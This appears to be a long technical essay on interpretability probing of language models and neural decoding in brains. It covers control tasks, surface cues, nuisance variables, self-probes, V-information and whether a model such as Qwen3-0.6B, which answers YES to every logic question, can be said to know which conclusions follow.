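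English has no sentence whose subject is neither singular nor plural, so no real input produces the hidden state that INLP is meant to create. Canby and colleagues suggest that this may explain INLP's low completeness, because the checking probe was never trained on such a state and its output may mean little. The network's remaining layers were not trained on such states either, so they may produce a wrong word even if they normally don't use the subject's number.

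AlterRep used the same classifiers as INLP but aimed for a state that a real sentence could produce, such as one with "boys" in place of "boy". Large interventions can still overshoot. KAPPA, for example, greatly amplified the knowledge probe's scores. Such a large intervention shows that a direction can control an answer, but the direction may have much less influence at its normal values.

### Compared with silencing a brain area

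A projection can remove one variable from a layer and leave the others nearly intact, whereas muscimol silences all the nearby neurons at once. A projection can therefore help show which of the signals in a layer matter. But what it removes depends on the method. INLP and LEACE remove very different parts of a hidden state to erase the same property, while a brain area stays the same whichever decoder researchers use.

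Researchers can also run a network on the same input with and without an intervention, so fatigue, motivation and chance variation cannot explain a changed answer. In animals, they have to compare different trials, often from different days.

Networks compensate for disruption differently from brains. Monkeys adapted to the silencing of LIP over a session, so their first trials revealed the impairment. A network with fixed weights can't learn to compensate, but its existing backup pathways work from the first input, so there is no early period in which to see the impairment. To reveal it, researchers have to remove the information from several layers and tokens at once, which increases the risk of damaging something else.

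The cautions about silencing apply to networks too, because a model may still perform a task without a signal it normally uses, and altering a hidden state can disrupt later layers.

As with intersection information in animals, researchers can first check, without intervening, whether the probe and the model make errors on the same questions. If the errors overlap, a good next step is to copy the value along the probe's direction from one real input into another that differs only in the property of interest, which keeps the value itself within its normal range. Measuring both the AUC of the logit margin and the number of flipped answers would then show whether the signal helps the model tell the cases apart or only makes one answer more likely.

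## When a probe succeeds for reasons other than the model's knowledge

Removing a signal from a network can show whether the network uses it. But a probe can also score well on something the network never computed, in which case there is no knowledge for the network to use. This can happen in several ways, and each needs its own control.

### The probe learns the task

A hidden state usually reveals which word the network has just read. A flexible probe can therefore memorize a label for each word in its training data and look it up later, even if the network has computed nothing about the label. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's success could come from memorization.

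They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using 45 different tags. For comparison they built a control task, in which they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in all sentences. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing which word has which tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

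| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points on parts of speech but by 21.6 points on random tags. Its high accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units restored much of the selectivity, the gap between accuracy on the real task and on random tags, and barely lowered accuracy on parts of speech.

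The control task also reversed the ranking of two ELMo layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 vs. 31.4). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because word identity is easier to decode there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to selectivity as a measure because random tags don't behave like language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but its tag in the control task never changes, so the best strategy is pure memorization. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that worked by prompting the model scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper therefore questions whether success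 on random tags comes only from the probe. If a network clearly marks word identity, any word-based label is easier to learn, so selectivity depends on the network too.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. A probe that needs many parameters or examples has a longer description, even if it eventually becomes as accurate as a simpler one.

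Memorizing words helps a probe only if the same words appear in the test data with the same labels. Memorizing a random label for each logic problem wouldn't help with new problems, so the held-out structures that Villuri and colleagues used already prevent most of this error. But a probe may still recognize a group of cases that tend to share a label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether a hidden state copied from a model's written reasoning would help the model answer correctly without reasoning. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To control for this, the researchers trained new probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes outperformed their controls, with an average AUC lead of about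 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't explain their success.

### Surface cues in the text

A surface cue is a visible property of the text, such as its length, that predicts the label without any access to the model's internals. In the logic tests described earlier, the models judged conclusions that someone else had supplied. Villuri and colleagues also had models write the conclusions themselves, which is closer to how most studies of hidden knowledge work. They then compared probes of the hidden states with a classifier that saw only ten features of the written answer, covering its length, format and completeness. The table shows the AUCs on material outside the training data:

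| How the researchers labelled answers | Ten visible features | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword overlap | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| Two AI judges, strict standard (4B model) | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| Two AI judges, lenient standard (4B model) | 0.970 | 0.837 |

Adding the hidden states to the ten features did not improve the predictions. The models mostly failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, so a classifier could detect many errors without using any logic.

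The labels themselves were a problem, because keyword matching counted 15.7% of answers as correct, while the judges, using a strict standard, accepted only 5.5%. Whether an answer contains the right keywords depends partly on its length and wording, and hidden states carry information about both. A probe can therefore predict keyword labels well even if it detects nothing about whether the reasoning is right. Testing on new material doesn't expose the error, because the labels there are related to wording in the same way.

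Villuri and colleagues also probed the models before they began to write. Four measures of problem difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted success on new material better than any probe.

The hidden states may still have contained information about correctness, but the experiment couldn't demonstrate it. The YES-or-NO version of the task leaves less room for surface cues because the answer is a single word. On that version, the probe reached an AUC of 0.964, well above the 0.759 from word overlap between the conclusion and the premises and the 0.642 from a separate text encoder.

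Even with good labels, a probe may only be detecting which questions are hard. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested for this by adding question difficulty to the baseline. Hidden states from early in the model's reasoning then added little when comparing answers to different questions, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question.

Input length can have a similar effect. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *GRADE*, asked models questions with and without retrieved documents. In a two-dimensional plot of the final layer's hidden states, the points separated by whether the prompt included documents, not by whether the answer was right. Across questions that Llama 3.1 8B could not answer even with the documents, a measure of how many dimensions the hidden states occupied correlated at 0.59 with input length, though the model was no closer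 to answering. A method that treats this measure as a sign of knowledge would partly be measuring length. The plot is weaker evidence, because it mainly shows which hidden states are close together overall, and a probe might still find a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Correlated properties

A probe can also read a property that comes from the network's own processing but is not the one the researcher meant. Suppose a probe is supposed to score restaurant reviews for the quality of the service. Let T be 1 for good service and 0 for bad, and let N be 1 for good food and 0 for bad. Consider a probe whose score is

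s = T + 0.5N

Reviews with good service score 1 or 1.5, and reviews with bad service score 0 or 0.5. Every good-service review ranks above every bad-service one, so the AUC is 1. But changing only the food still moves the score by 0.5, half as much as changing only the service. A probe that scored service alone (s = T) would have the same AUC and ignore the food.

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, measured how much real probes differ in this way. The training data linked each target to a nuisance variable, so that the two matched in 90% of cases. Klein then used edited texts in which only the nuisance variable changed, such as a review with the same service but worse food, and measured how far the probe's score moved. The table gives this shift as a percentage of the average difference between the two target classes, for probes of Qwen2.5-7B:

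| Target | Nuisance variable | Range among equally accurate probes | Probe chosen for accuracy | Probe with nuisance erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad service | Food | 54–83% | 69% | 34% |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 9–42% | 22% | 3% |
| Negative review | First-person wording | 11–22% | 17% | 7% |
| Negative review | Negation | 3–12% | 4% | 0% |

In the first row, rewriting only a review's comments about the food moved the "service" score most of the way to the other class. A probe's accuracy did not reliably indicate whether it had this problem. Among the competitive probes, the rank correlation between AUC and sensitivity to the nuisance variable ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across settings.

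First-person words such as "I" and "my" are about equally common in positive and negative reviews, but the probes relied on them because Klein's training data linked them to negative reviews. The probes relied less on negation, which does accompany negative opinions in ordinary reviews. Probes therefore learn more from the correlations in their training set than from how language normally works. When Klein trained probes on data without the correlation, the systematic shift mostly disappeared, though food still affected some of the service probes.

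For the last column, Klein projected out the directions associated with the nuisance variable before fitting the probe. This reduced the AUC by no more than 0.007 on average in any setting. But the method requires a researcher to think of the nuisance variable and have labels for it. For example, a truth probe trained on familiar truths and obscure falsehoods might rely on familiarity, and erasing sentence length would not reveal that. The edits are also imperfect. Two AI judges had to agree that each edit changed only what it should, and they accepted just 41% of the food edits.

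#### Predicting the hidden state instead

Probe scores for different properties are hard to compare. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) probed wav2vec2, a network that processes speech. At the best layer for each property, a probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The two tasks differ in difficulty and number of labels, and the best scores came from different layers, so the gap doesn't show that the network mainly represents who is talking.

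The researchers therefore reversed the direction of prediction. Their encoding probe predicts the hidden state from a set of known properties, including the speaker, the speech sound, the acoustics, the words and the grammar. Its error is the unexplained variance,

UV = 1 − R²

where R² is the share of the variation in the hidden states that the probe predicts. The researchers removed one kind of property at a time, refitted the encoding probe and measured how much UV rose. Removing speech sounds raised it more than removing the speaker's identity, even though an ordinary probe could read the speaker more accurately. In a version of the network fine-tuned to recognize speakers, the top layers were almost entirely devoted to speaker identity. An ordinary probe could still read speech sounds from those layers well above the baseline, although the sounds explained almost none of the variation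 there.

The encoding probe can also separate properties that usually occur together. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe for grammar may only be detecting which word is present. Shen and colleagues found that removing grammatical properties raised UV even when the encoding probe still received a vector for each word. So word identity, at least as those vectors capture it, does not fully explain why grammar is decodable.

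The size of these effects depends on how the researcher describes each property. Reducing the word vectors from 100 dimensions to 25 cut their apparent contribution to about 57% of its original size. Like an ordinary probe, the encoding probe doesn't show whether the model uses a property to answer.

### Another model's hidden states

Many studies find that a probe can use a model's hidden state at the end of a question to predict whether the model will answer correctly. But the probe may be relying on features of the question that any other model would also represent, such as how obscure the subject is, rather than on the model's self-knowledge.

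In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's hidden states contain private information about its own reliability. They trained probes to predict one model's success from another model's hidden states. For example, they might give Qwen and Llama the same questions and train a probe on Llama's hidden states to predict which ones Qwen would answer correctly. If Qwen's hidden states contain such information, a probe trained on them (a self-probe) should do better.

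On the full test sets, self-probes had no consistent advantage over the best probe of another model. The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. One reason for the result is that the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so a sign that Llama will succeed is also a fairly good sign that Qwen will.

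The researchers therefore looked separately at questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. The table shows the self-probe's lead in AUC on these questions, averaged over layers, in a version of the comparison that also included probes of the larger Qwen3-32B as competitors:

| | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | +0.034 | +0.018 | +0.015 |
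| HotpotQA (facts) | +0.025 | +0.020 | +0.015 |
| Mintaka (facts) | +0.023 | +0.032 | +0.016 |
| MATH (mathematics) | −0.010 | −0.011 | −0.004 |

In the main comparison, which excluded the larger model, the self-probe significantly outperformed the other models' probes in all nine factual cases. It had no advantage in mathematics, and on the school-level problems of GSM1K it did worse than the other probes at most layers. The factual lead was absent in the early layers and grew from about layer 10 to 15 onward, which would fit a signal that builds up as the model recalls a fact. The difficulty of a mathematics problem may depend mostly on the problem itself, which every model can read.

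Even the factual advantage is small. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the published figures imply an AUC of about 0.53 for the self-probe and 0.50 for its best competitor. The test also puts the competitors at a disadvantage. The researchers trained every probe on all the questions, where a sign of Llama's success usually means that Qwen succeeds too. On the questions where only one of the two models succeeds, the same sign always means that Qwen fails. Part of the self-probe's lead may therefore come from signals that mislead its competitors. Such signals would still be specific to one model, so the result supports the existence of some private information but leaves the amount uncertain.

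Much of the probes' performance probably came from detecting the question's topic. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, the probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets. On GSM1K they fell to chance, since a mention of a savings account doesn't indicate how hard a problem's arithmetic is.

Another model's success counts against a probe when the claim is that a model has special access to its own reliability, but not when the claim is only that its hidden states contain certain information. In the logic task, the hidden states of a different model, Phi-3.5, gave an AUC of 0.990, higher than the 0.964 from Qwen3-0.6B's own. This is no reason to doubt that Qwen's hidden states contain the verdict, because any capable model can work out whether a conclusion follows.

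### Labels as hints

A probe's training labels also help define the question it is meant to answer. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (Maiya, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much this helps. The models in the study judged which of two texts was better in some respect, such as which summary was more coherent.

The researchers ran each prompt twice, ending it once with "Choice 1" and once with "Choice 2". They subtracted one hidden state from the other, which cancels whatever the two prompts share, and also removed the average effect of the different endings. One kind of probe then used 5,000 labelled comparisons to find the best direction. Another used no labels and took the direction along which the differences varied most.

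In every model except the smallest, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, the probe without labels agreed with human judgments better than the model's own answers did. Position bias didn't put the models' answers at a disadvantage, because the researchers averaged them over both orders. Labels therefore can't explain the whole advantage of probes. However, someone still has to specify at least which end of the probe's direction means "better", because the method doesn't identify it.

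Labels improved the probes further, more for text quality than for common sense. Maiya and colleagues attribute the difference to how subjective the tasks are. It is fairly clear which ending makes sense for a story, but people can mean different things by "coherence" or "empathy". Training on thousands of ratings fits a probe to the standards of a particular group of raters, which a model given only the word "coherence" has to infer.

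A fair comparison would give the model the same labels as the probe. Researchers could put them in the prompt as worked examples, which can also correct a misplaced decision cutoff. They could also use the labels to fit a correction to the model's output scores, or to fine-tune the model. Maiya and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, but probes trained on the same number of examples did better at every size. In the earlier study of GPT2-XL by Liu and colleagues, fine-tuning put the model ahead of the probe on two of three datasets.

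These results can both be right, because fine-tuning adjusts far more parameters than a linear probe has and may need more examples. Maiya and colleagues expect fine-tuning to overtake probes when labels are plentiful. Testing both methods with several numbers of labels would help show whether the probe reaches information that the model's output cannot, or just learns the task from fewer examples.

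### How to read a score of 0.6

Many of these problems come down to judging a score without knowing what it should be compared with. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes two reference points. The floor is the best prediction from a simple description of the input, such as the letters in a place name. The ceiling is the best prediction from everything in the input. The distance between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

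U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose a probe scores 0.6. If the floor is 0.1 and the ceiling is 0.7, U is 0.83, so the hidden states contain most of what could be learned beyond the simple description. If the floor is 0.55 and the ceiling is 1, U is only 0.11. If the floor is 0.65, U is negative, and the score provides no evidence that the network worked out anything beyond the simple description.

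Garg applied this to four well-known claims about what language models and related networks represent. The scores for places are R² values, and the rest are accuracies:

| What the probe predicts | Simple description | Floor | Probe | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | Spelling of the name | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Location of places in New York City | Spelling of the name | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
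| Age of a chatbot's user | Words in the conversation | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| Truth of Spanish–English translations | Wording of the statement | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Othello board, black or white pieces | Who placed each piece | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello board, own or opponent's pieces | Who placed each piece | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

(The place scores come from Llama-2-70B, and the Othello scores from linear probes.)

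A probe for world locations reaches a raw R² of 0.91, but spelling alone gives 0.61, so the model clearly adds a good deal, though less than the raw score suggests. Place names in New York City often contain a borough or a number, and these cues account for nearly all of the score there. The conversations used to predict age came from role-play written to reveal the user's traits, so their wording revealed the user's age. If a probe only matches the high accuracy possible from the words alone, its result doesn't show whether the model represents age.

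The floor for the truth probe is at chance because the probe was trained on statements comparing two numbers, and translations don't contain the same wording cues. Within the number statements, wording alone predicts truth with up to 99% accuracy, so a high probe score there would mean little. When Garg's wording classifier was trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones, it got every statement wrong, because the cue that had indicated truth now indicated falsehood. On the same test, the probe of Llama-2-13B was right only 7% of the time, and the probe of Llama-2-70B was right 55% of the time. A probe that seems to detect truth in one dataset can therefore be detecting something close to a surface cue.

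These values of U are approximate. Garg could not estimate how well the input predicts the truth of a statement or the location of a city, and so set the ceiling at 1, which lowers any positive U. A better text classifier might raise the floor, which would lower U further. For Othello, the ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board.

Ceilings matter most when the data change. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several simulated studies, then gave them noisier studies. The probe's R² for one hidden quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the noisier inputs contained less information about that quantity. U rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82, so the network kept about the same share of the available information. Without the ceiling, the drop in R² could suggest that the network had stopped representing the quantity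 properly.

The method also works for brains. In one dataset, a device bumped an animal's arm while electrodes recorded from its somatosensory cortex. A decoder predicted the change in force along one axis from these recordings with an R² of 0.745. Predicting it from the arm's state before the bump gave an R² of 0.11, the floor, and adding the bump's direction and size gave 0.99, the ceiling, so U was 0.72. The floor makes little difference here. The ceiling is less strict than in a network, because the brain may have information about the arm that the researchers did not measure.

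### When a probe scores too low

The black-or-white Othello probe in the table scored below its floor because of the choice of labels and probe. A nonlinear probe for the same labels reached 0.89, well above the floor, which shows that the network represented which pieces later moves had flipped as well as who placed each piece.

A more flexible probe reduces this risk but is more able to memorize the task, which is the problem control tasks are meant to detect. Hewitt and Liang also had probes predict which other word in a sentence each word depends on grammatically. A probe with a hidden layer reached 92.3% accuracy, and a simpler one reached 89.0%. But the hidden-layer probe scored 93.0% on the control task, slightly higher than on the real one. Its extra 3.3 points on the real task could come from structure in ELMo that the simpler probe missed, or only from its greater ability to memorize.

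Trying both linear and nonlinear probes can rule out some explanations. Ashuach and colleagues repeated their experiments with small nonlinear probes and again found no self-probe advantage in mathematics, so the linear probes had not missed an advantage that small nonlinear probes could detect.

A probe's accuracy also depends on the number of training examples. Garg fitted the Othello probes on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the original studies, and therefore treats their accuracies as lower bounds. If a probe's accuracy is still rising as the researcher adds examples, as it was in the large recordings from mouse visual cortex, its final score reflects the size of the experiment as much as the network.

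## What knowledge requires beyond decodability

Even when a decoder passes every control, so that its success comes from information in the recorded activity, researchers disagree about whether the animal or model represents that information, let alone knows it.

### The decoder's dictum

Brain imaging researchers often treat the ability to decode information from a pattern of neural activity as strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. Ritchie and colleagues call this inference the "decoder's dictum". By "represents", they mean that the activity carries the information and plays a role in the brain because it does so.

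The dictum depends on the decoder being similar to the brain. A neuron that receives signals from many others can compute something like a weighted sum, so it could extract whatever a linear decoder can. Many researchers distrust nonlinear decoders because they might find information that the brain cannot read.

Ritchie and colleagues argue that the dictum is false because linear decoders are also "informationally greedy", meaning that they use any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain does. In one brain-imaging study, a decoder classified visual stimuli with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex but only 65% from the human counterpart of area MT. Other scans have also found motion easier to decode from the primary visual cortex. Yet most MT neurons encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion.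 Later work found a bias in the early visual areas' responses that appears to explain the mismatch.

This example shows that decoding accuracy is a poor guide to which area specializes in motion, but not that the primary visual cortex fails to represent motion. It also depends partly on the coarseness of brain scans, which isn't a problem with hidden states. But probes of networks can also rely on any information that correlates with what they are trained to predict, as with the probes that used comments about food to score a restaurant's service.

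#### Objections

Ritchie and colleagues cite examples of the dictum in influential studies and reviews, including one that defines information as "explicitly represented" if a linear combination of neural activity can extract it. They use these examples to answer the objection that no careful scientist believes the dictum.

The motion results count against the idea that the dictum might hold for the areas where decoding works best. Poor decoding can be just as misleading. In macaques, researchers could not tell from brain scans of certain face-selective areas whose face the animal was seeing, although recordings from single neurons show that these areas strongly represent identity.

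A more promising defense of decoding links it to behavior. When people judged shapes in a scanner, researchers could decode the shape's category from both the early visual cortex and the lateral occipital cortex, a later area. Only the later area's decoding succeeded on correct trials and failed on errors. Ritchie and colleagues accept this as evidence that the later area's information guides behavior, but they don't think such links are enough, because information can track behavior even if later areas can't use it until the brain has changed its format.

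#### Their alternative

They propose testing a psychological model of how a person uses the activity. In one study, people rated how similar pictures of animals and objects were. Where brain activity matched these ratings, the patterns for the pictures fell along a continuum from less to more animate. Other studies predicted reaction times from how far an activity pattern was from the decoder's decision boundary, as Grootswagers and colleagues later did.

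Ritchie and colleagues argue that if the arrangement of the patterns predicts behavior, the information is probably in a usable format. That is reasonable, but neither this test nor intersection information can distinguish the signal that drives a choice from a copy of it, so researchers would still need to intervene.

*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) distinguishes decoders used only to measure information from models of how later brain areas read it. The brain is itself a deep network, so it may be able to read codes much more complex than linear ones. A linear decoder can therefore miss information that the brain uses, as well as find information that the brain doesn't use.

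### Information for whom?

In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, Brette (2018) argues more broadly that it is often misleading to speak of neurons as "encoding" things at all, for three reasons.

The first objection to describing neural activity as a code is that the code depends on details of the experiment that the activity doesn't carry. For example, a neuron may fire more when a line tilts or when its contrast rises, so ten spikes indicate a 30° tilt only if the experimenter has held the contrast fixed. The second is that a code informs only someone who already knows what its symbols stand for. The experimenter knows which picture was on the screen, but the animal has only its own neural activity and must learn about the world from how its sensations and actions relate. The third is that coding implies a one-way chain from stimulus to response, while the brain is full of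 loops and constantly interacts with its surroundings.

In *Neural coding* (2019), his reply to commentators, Brette notes that the cells that set the heartbeat fire faster as running speed increases, but few people would say that they encode speed. He asks for whom a supposed neural code is information. If another part of the brain decodes it, one must then explain how that part understands the result, and so on without end. He accepts the coding metaphor for some problems of transmission, such as how the eye sends signals through the optic nerve.

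Barack and Jaegle (2019), in *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, answer only Brette's causal argument. They point out that biologists say the heart's function is to circulate blood, even though the goal this serves belongs to the whole animal, so parts of a brain can have functions too. They also argue that Brette confuses the structure of a concept with the structure of the brain, since "encode, then decode" is a linear description but can apply to each connection in a system full of loops. Harnad (2019), in *Codes, communication and cognition*, agrees that it would be a mistake to posit a code that needs a reader inside the head, but thinks Brette is "preaching to the converted".

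Barack and Jaegle's reply seems right about causes, but it doesn't address the argument about context, which is more troubling for decoding. The same problem arises in language models. For the model that always answers YES, the best cutoff on the logit margin depends on how the question is phrased, so the same margin can indicate "valid" under one phrasing and "invalid" under another.

Brette argued earlier, in *Philosophy of the Spike* (2015), that neuroscientists should ask which features of neural activity have a causal role instead of which ones vary with the stimulus. The experiments that changed spike rate and timing in mice show that researchers can follow that advice without giving up the word "code".

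### Ranking and usable information

Researchers who study language models talk about knowledge more often than representation, and they use several standards for what counts as knowledge. Qwen3-0.6B, the small model that answered YES to all 1,200 logic questions, is a useful test case because it meets some of these standards but not others.

Gekhman and colleagues measure knowledge by how well a score computed from the model ranks correct answers above wrong ones. They prefer a ranking to a single answer, which can depend on the wording of the question or on how words are sampled from the model. They also argue that a probe that labels individual statements as true or false may detect only the model's uncertainty, and that knowing one answer is wrong isn't the same as knowing the right one.

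Their full definition averages over every phrasing of a question, but their experiment used only one phrasing per question. The definition also ignores related facts, so a model could count as knowing that Paris is the capital of France without knowing that Paris is in France.

By this standard, Qwen3-0.6B knows a good deal about which conclusions follow, because a probe of its hidden states reliably ranks valid conclusions above invalid ones. (The probe's ranking compares conclusions across problems, while Gekhman and colleagues compare answers to the same question.) But little of this knowledge is hidden, since the model's logit margin ranks the conclusions nearly as well. Villuri and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.057 to 0.096 for the probe's advantage in AUC. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the advantage was only about 0.01, and the intervals barely excluded zero.

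#### V-information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure how much an observer with limited abilities can learn. Let X be the hidden state, Y the label, and V the set of prediction rules that the observer may use. Each rule f gives a probability to each label. The observer's remaining uncertainty after seeing X is the smallest average loss that any allowed rule can achieve:

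H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

The V-information is the amount by which seeing X reduces this uncertainty:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

where ∅ means that the observer sees nothing. If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. In principle it contains everything in the original text, but a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing from it. Decrypting the message creates usable information, as a network's layers can, although neither can create mutual information.

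For Qwen3-0.6B, suppose the observer may sort hidden states with a weighted sum and a cutoff, and must state the same confidence in every verdict. Half of the conclusions are valid, so the observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. The probe is right 89.8% of the time. An observer who states that confidence has 0.48 bits of uncertainty left, so the hidden state provides at least 0.52 bits of usable information. The logit margin with a fitted cutoff is right 81.0% of the time and provides about 0.30 bits. The model's answer provides none, because it is always YES.

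Villuri and colleagues base their definitions on V-information. A model "knows" whether a conclusion is valid to the degree that a linear observer can predict validity from a layer's hidden states, and "expresses" it to the degree that the model's answer predicts validity. By these definitions, Qwen3-0.6B "knows" a lot about validity, but its answers don't predict it at all.

The result depends on the choice of observer. An unlimited observer could work out every answer from the premises alone, so the printed question would contain the full 1 bit, though we wouldn't say the page knows the answer. The observer therefore needs some limit, but researchers choose a linear one mainly for convenience. As *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out, what information is usable depends on the model that receives it. For a hidden state, that model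 is the remaining layers of the network, which may be able to use more or less information than a linear probe can.

### Influence and expression

A stricter standard requires the information to affect what the model does. In Qwen3-0.6B, it doesn't change the answer, because all the margins are far above zero. But the margin is usually lower for false conclusions, so if the model sampled its answers, it would answer NO more often for these than for true ones, though still rarely. Villuri and colleagues did not alter the hidden states, so they don't know whether the signal their probe reads lowers the margin.

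The information did affect the model's answers in one case, when the question was negated. Negation flipped every correct answer, so YES became the right response to a false conclusion. The model still answered YES most of the time, but it answered NO 40 times, 32 of them in response to false conclusions. Its accuracy dropped to 38%, worse than guessing. The model seemed to associate false conclusions with the word NO, regardless of how the question was worded.

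Another standard is whether the model can express the information under some ordinary prompt. Qwen3-0.6B fails when given the plain question but mostly succeeds when given four worked examples. The examples worked mainly by recentering the margins, so they seem to have brought out information that was already there. The model's success with written reasoning is weaker evidence of prior knowledge, because it may have worked out some of the verdicts while writing.

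This standard therefore needs to limit how much a prompt may add and specify how many prompts a model must answer correctly. Qwen3-0.6B knows which conclusions follow if one prompt is enough. But even the 4-billion-parameter model fails if it must answer correctly under every reasonable wording, because it reversed its judgments when it had to answer with arbitrary letters.

### What the model saw in training

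All of these standards assess a finished model without regard to what it had a chance to learn. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting with the training data. It uses OLMo 2, a family of language models whose training text is public, and divides answers by whether the fact appeared in that text and whether the model got it right. A wrong answer about a fact that did appear counts as "latent knowledge" if the model's internal signals are still strong, and as erased knowledge if they are weak. A wrong answer about a fact that never appeared falls into the "epistemic void" category.

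They wrote multiple-choice questions from passages in the training text, including passages about entities named only once in it. For the unseen questions, they used events that took place after OLMo 2's release. The table gives scores in percent:

| | 7B, accuracy | 7B, probe | 32B, accuracy | 32B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities seen once | 53.6 | 84.3 | 68.2 | 84.3 |
| Unseen, news quiz | 33.9 | 60.9 | 43.6 | 50.6 |
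| Unseen, current events | 32.9 | 64.3 | 43.8 | 51.1 |

The probe's score for rare entities was the same in both models, but the larger model's answers were more accurate. Ye and colleagues conclude that the smaller model had stored many rare facts that it couldn't retrieve. The 32-billion-parameter model correctly judged whether its own answers were right 84% of the time for academic topics in its training text, but only 53% to 55% of the time for unseen events.

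The size of the retrieval gap is uncertain because the two scores have different baselines. Guessing gives 25% accuracy on the questions, whereas a probe that separates right from wrong should score about 50% by chance. Ye and colleagues therefore rely mainly on how conditions rank within each measure. The contrast between seen and unseen facts is also exaggerated, because they removed any unseen question that one of the models had answered correctly in an earlier test. Because they counted only exact name matches, an entity "seen once" may also have appeared under another name.

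If a fact appears in a model's training data, failed retrieval becomes a more plausible explanation for a wrong answer, although the model may not have learned the fact. Exposure during training is less relevant to reasoning. One 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 solved 74% of a set of unseen school mathematics problems and 67% of another set that it had seen in training, so the difficulty of the problems mattered more than whether the model had seen them.

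This standard is therefore of little help with Qwen3-0.6B, whose full training text isn't public. Even if we knew the logic problems were new to the model, the standard would classify a YES to a valid conclusion as generalization and a YES to a false one as a void, although the model did the same thing both times.

### How the standards compare

| Standard | Does Qwen3-0.6B know which conclusions follow? |
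|---|---|
| A decoder can read it | Yes |
| The structure of the activity predicts behavior | Untestable from the answers, which never vary |
| Hidden states rank valid above invalid | Yes, but little of the knowledge is hidden |
| A linear observer can use it | Partly: at least 0.52 of 1 bit |
| It affects the output | It is reflected in the probabilities, but not in the answer to the original question |
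| The model can express it | No with the plain question, yes with four worked examples |
| The model saw it in training | Unknown |

#### The case for calling it knowledge

The best argument that Qwen3-0.6B knows which conclusions follow is that changing one number, the cutoff, is enough to bring its accuracy to 81%. The cutoff is the same for every problem, so it can't contain the answer to any of them. The information that separates one problem from another must have come from the model.

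We also don't usually require people to show what they know on every occasion. Gekhman and colleagues mention having a word on the tip of one's tongue, and the distinction in linguistics between competence (knowing a language) and performance (using it). If a student understood a logic test but misread the instructions and ticked "yes" throughout, they would score 50%, but a teacher who discovered the mistake would not conclude that the student knew no logic.

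This argument is weaker when only a probe trained on thousands of labels can recover the answer. Its weights contain far more than one number, so more of its success could come from the labels.

#### The case against

The best opposing argument is that knowledge should guide the behavior of the system that has it. Qwen3-0.6B accepts every false conclusion it is given, and a researcher has to correct it by supplying, for example, a new cutoff or worked examples. On this view, the good judgments belong to the model and the researcher together. Brette's question about neural codes applies here too, because the margin is informative to the researcher who sets the cutoff, but the model doesn't use it to produce its own answer.

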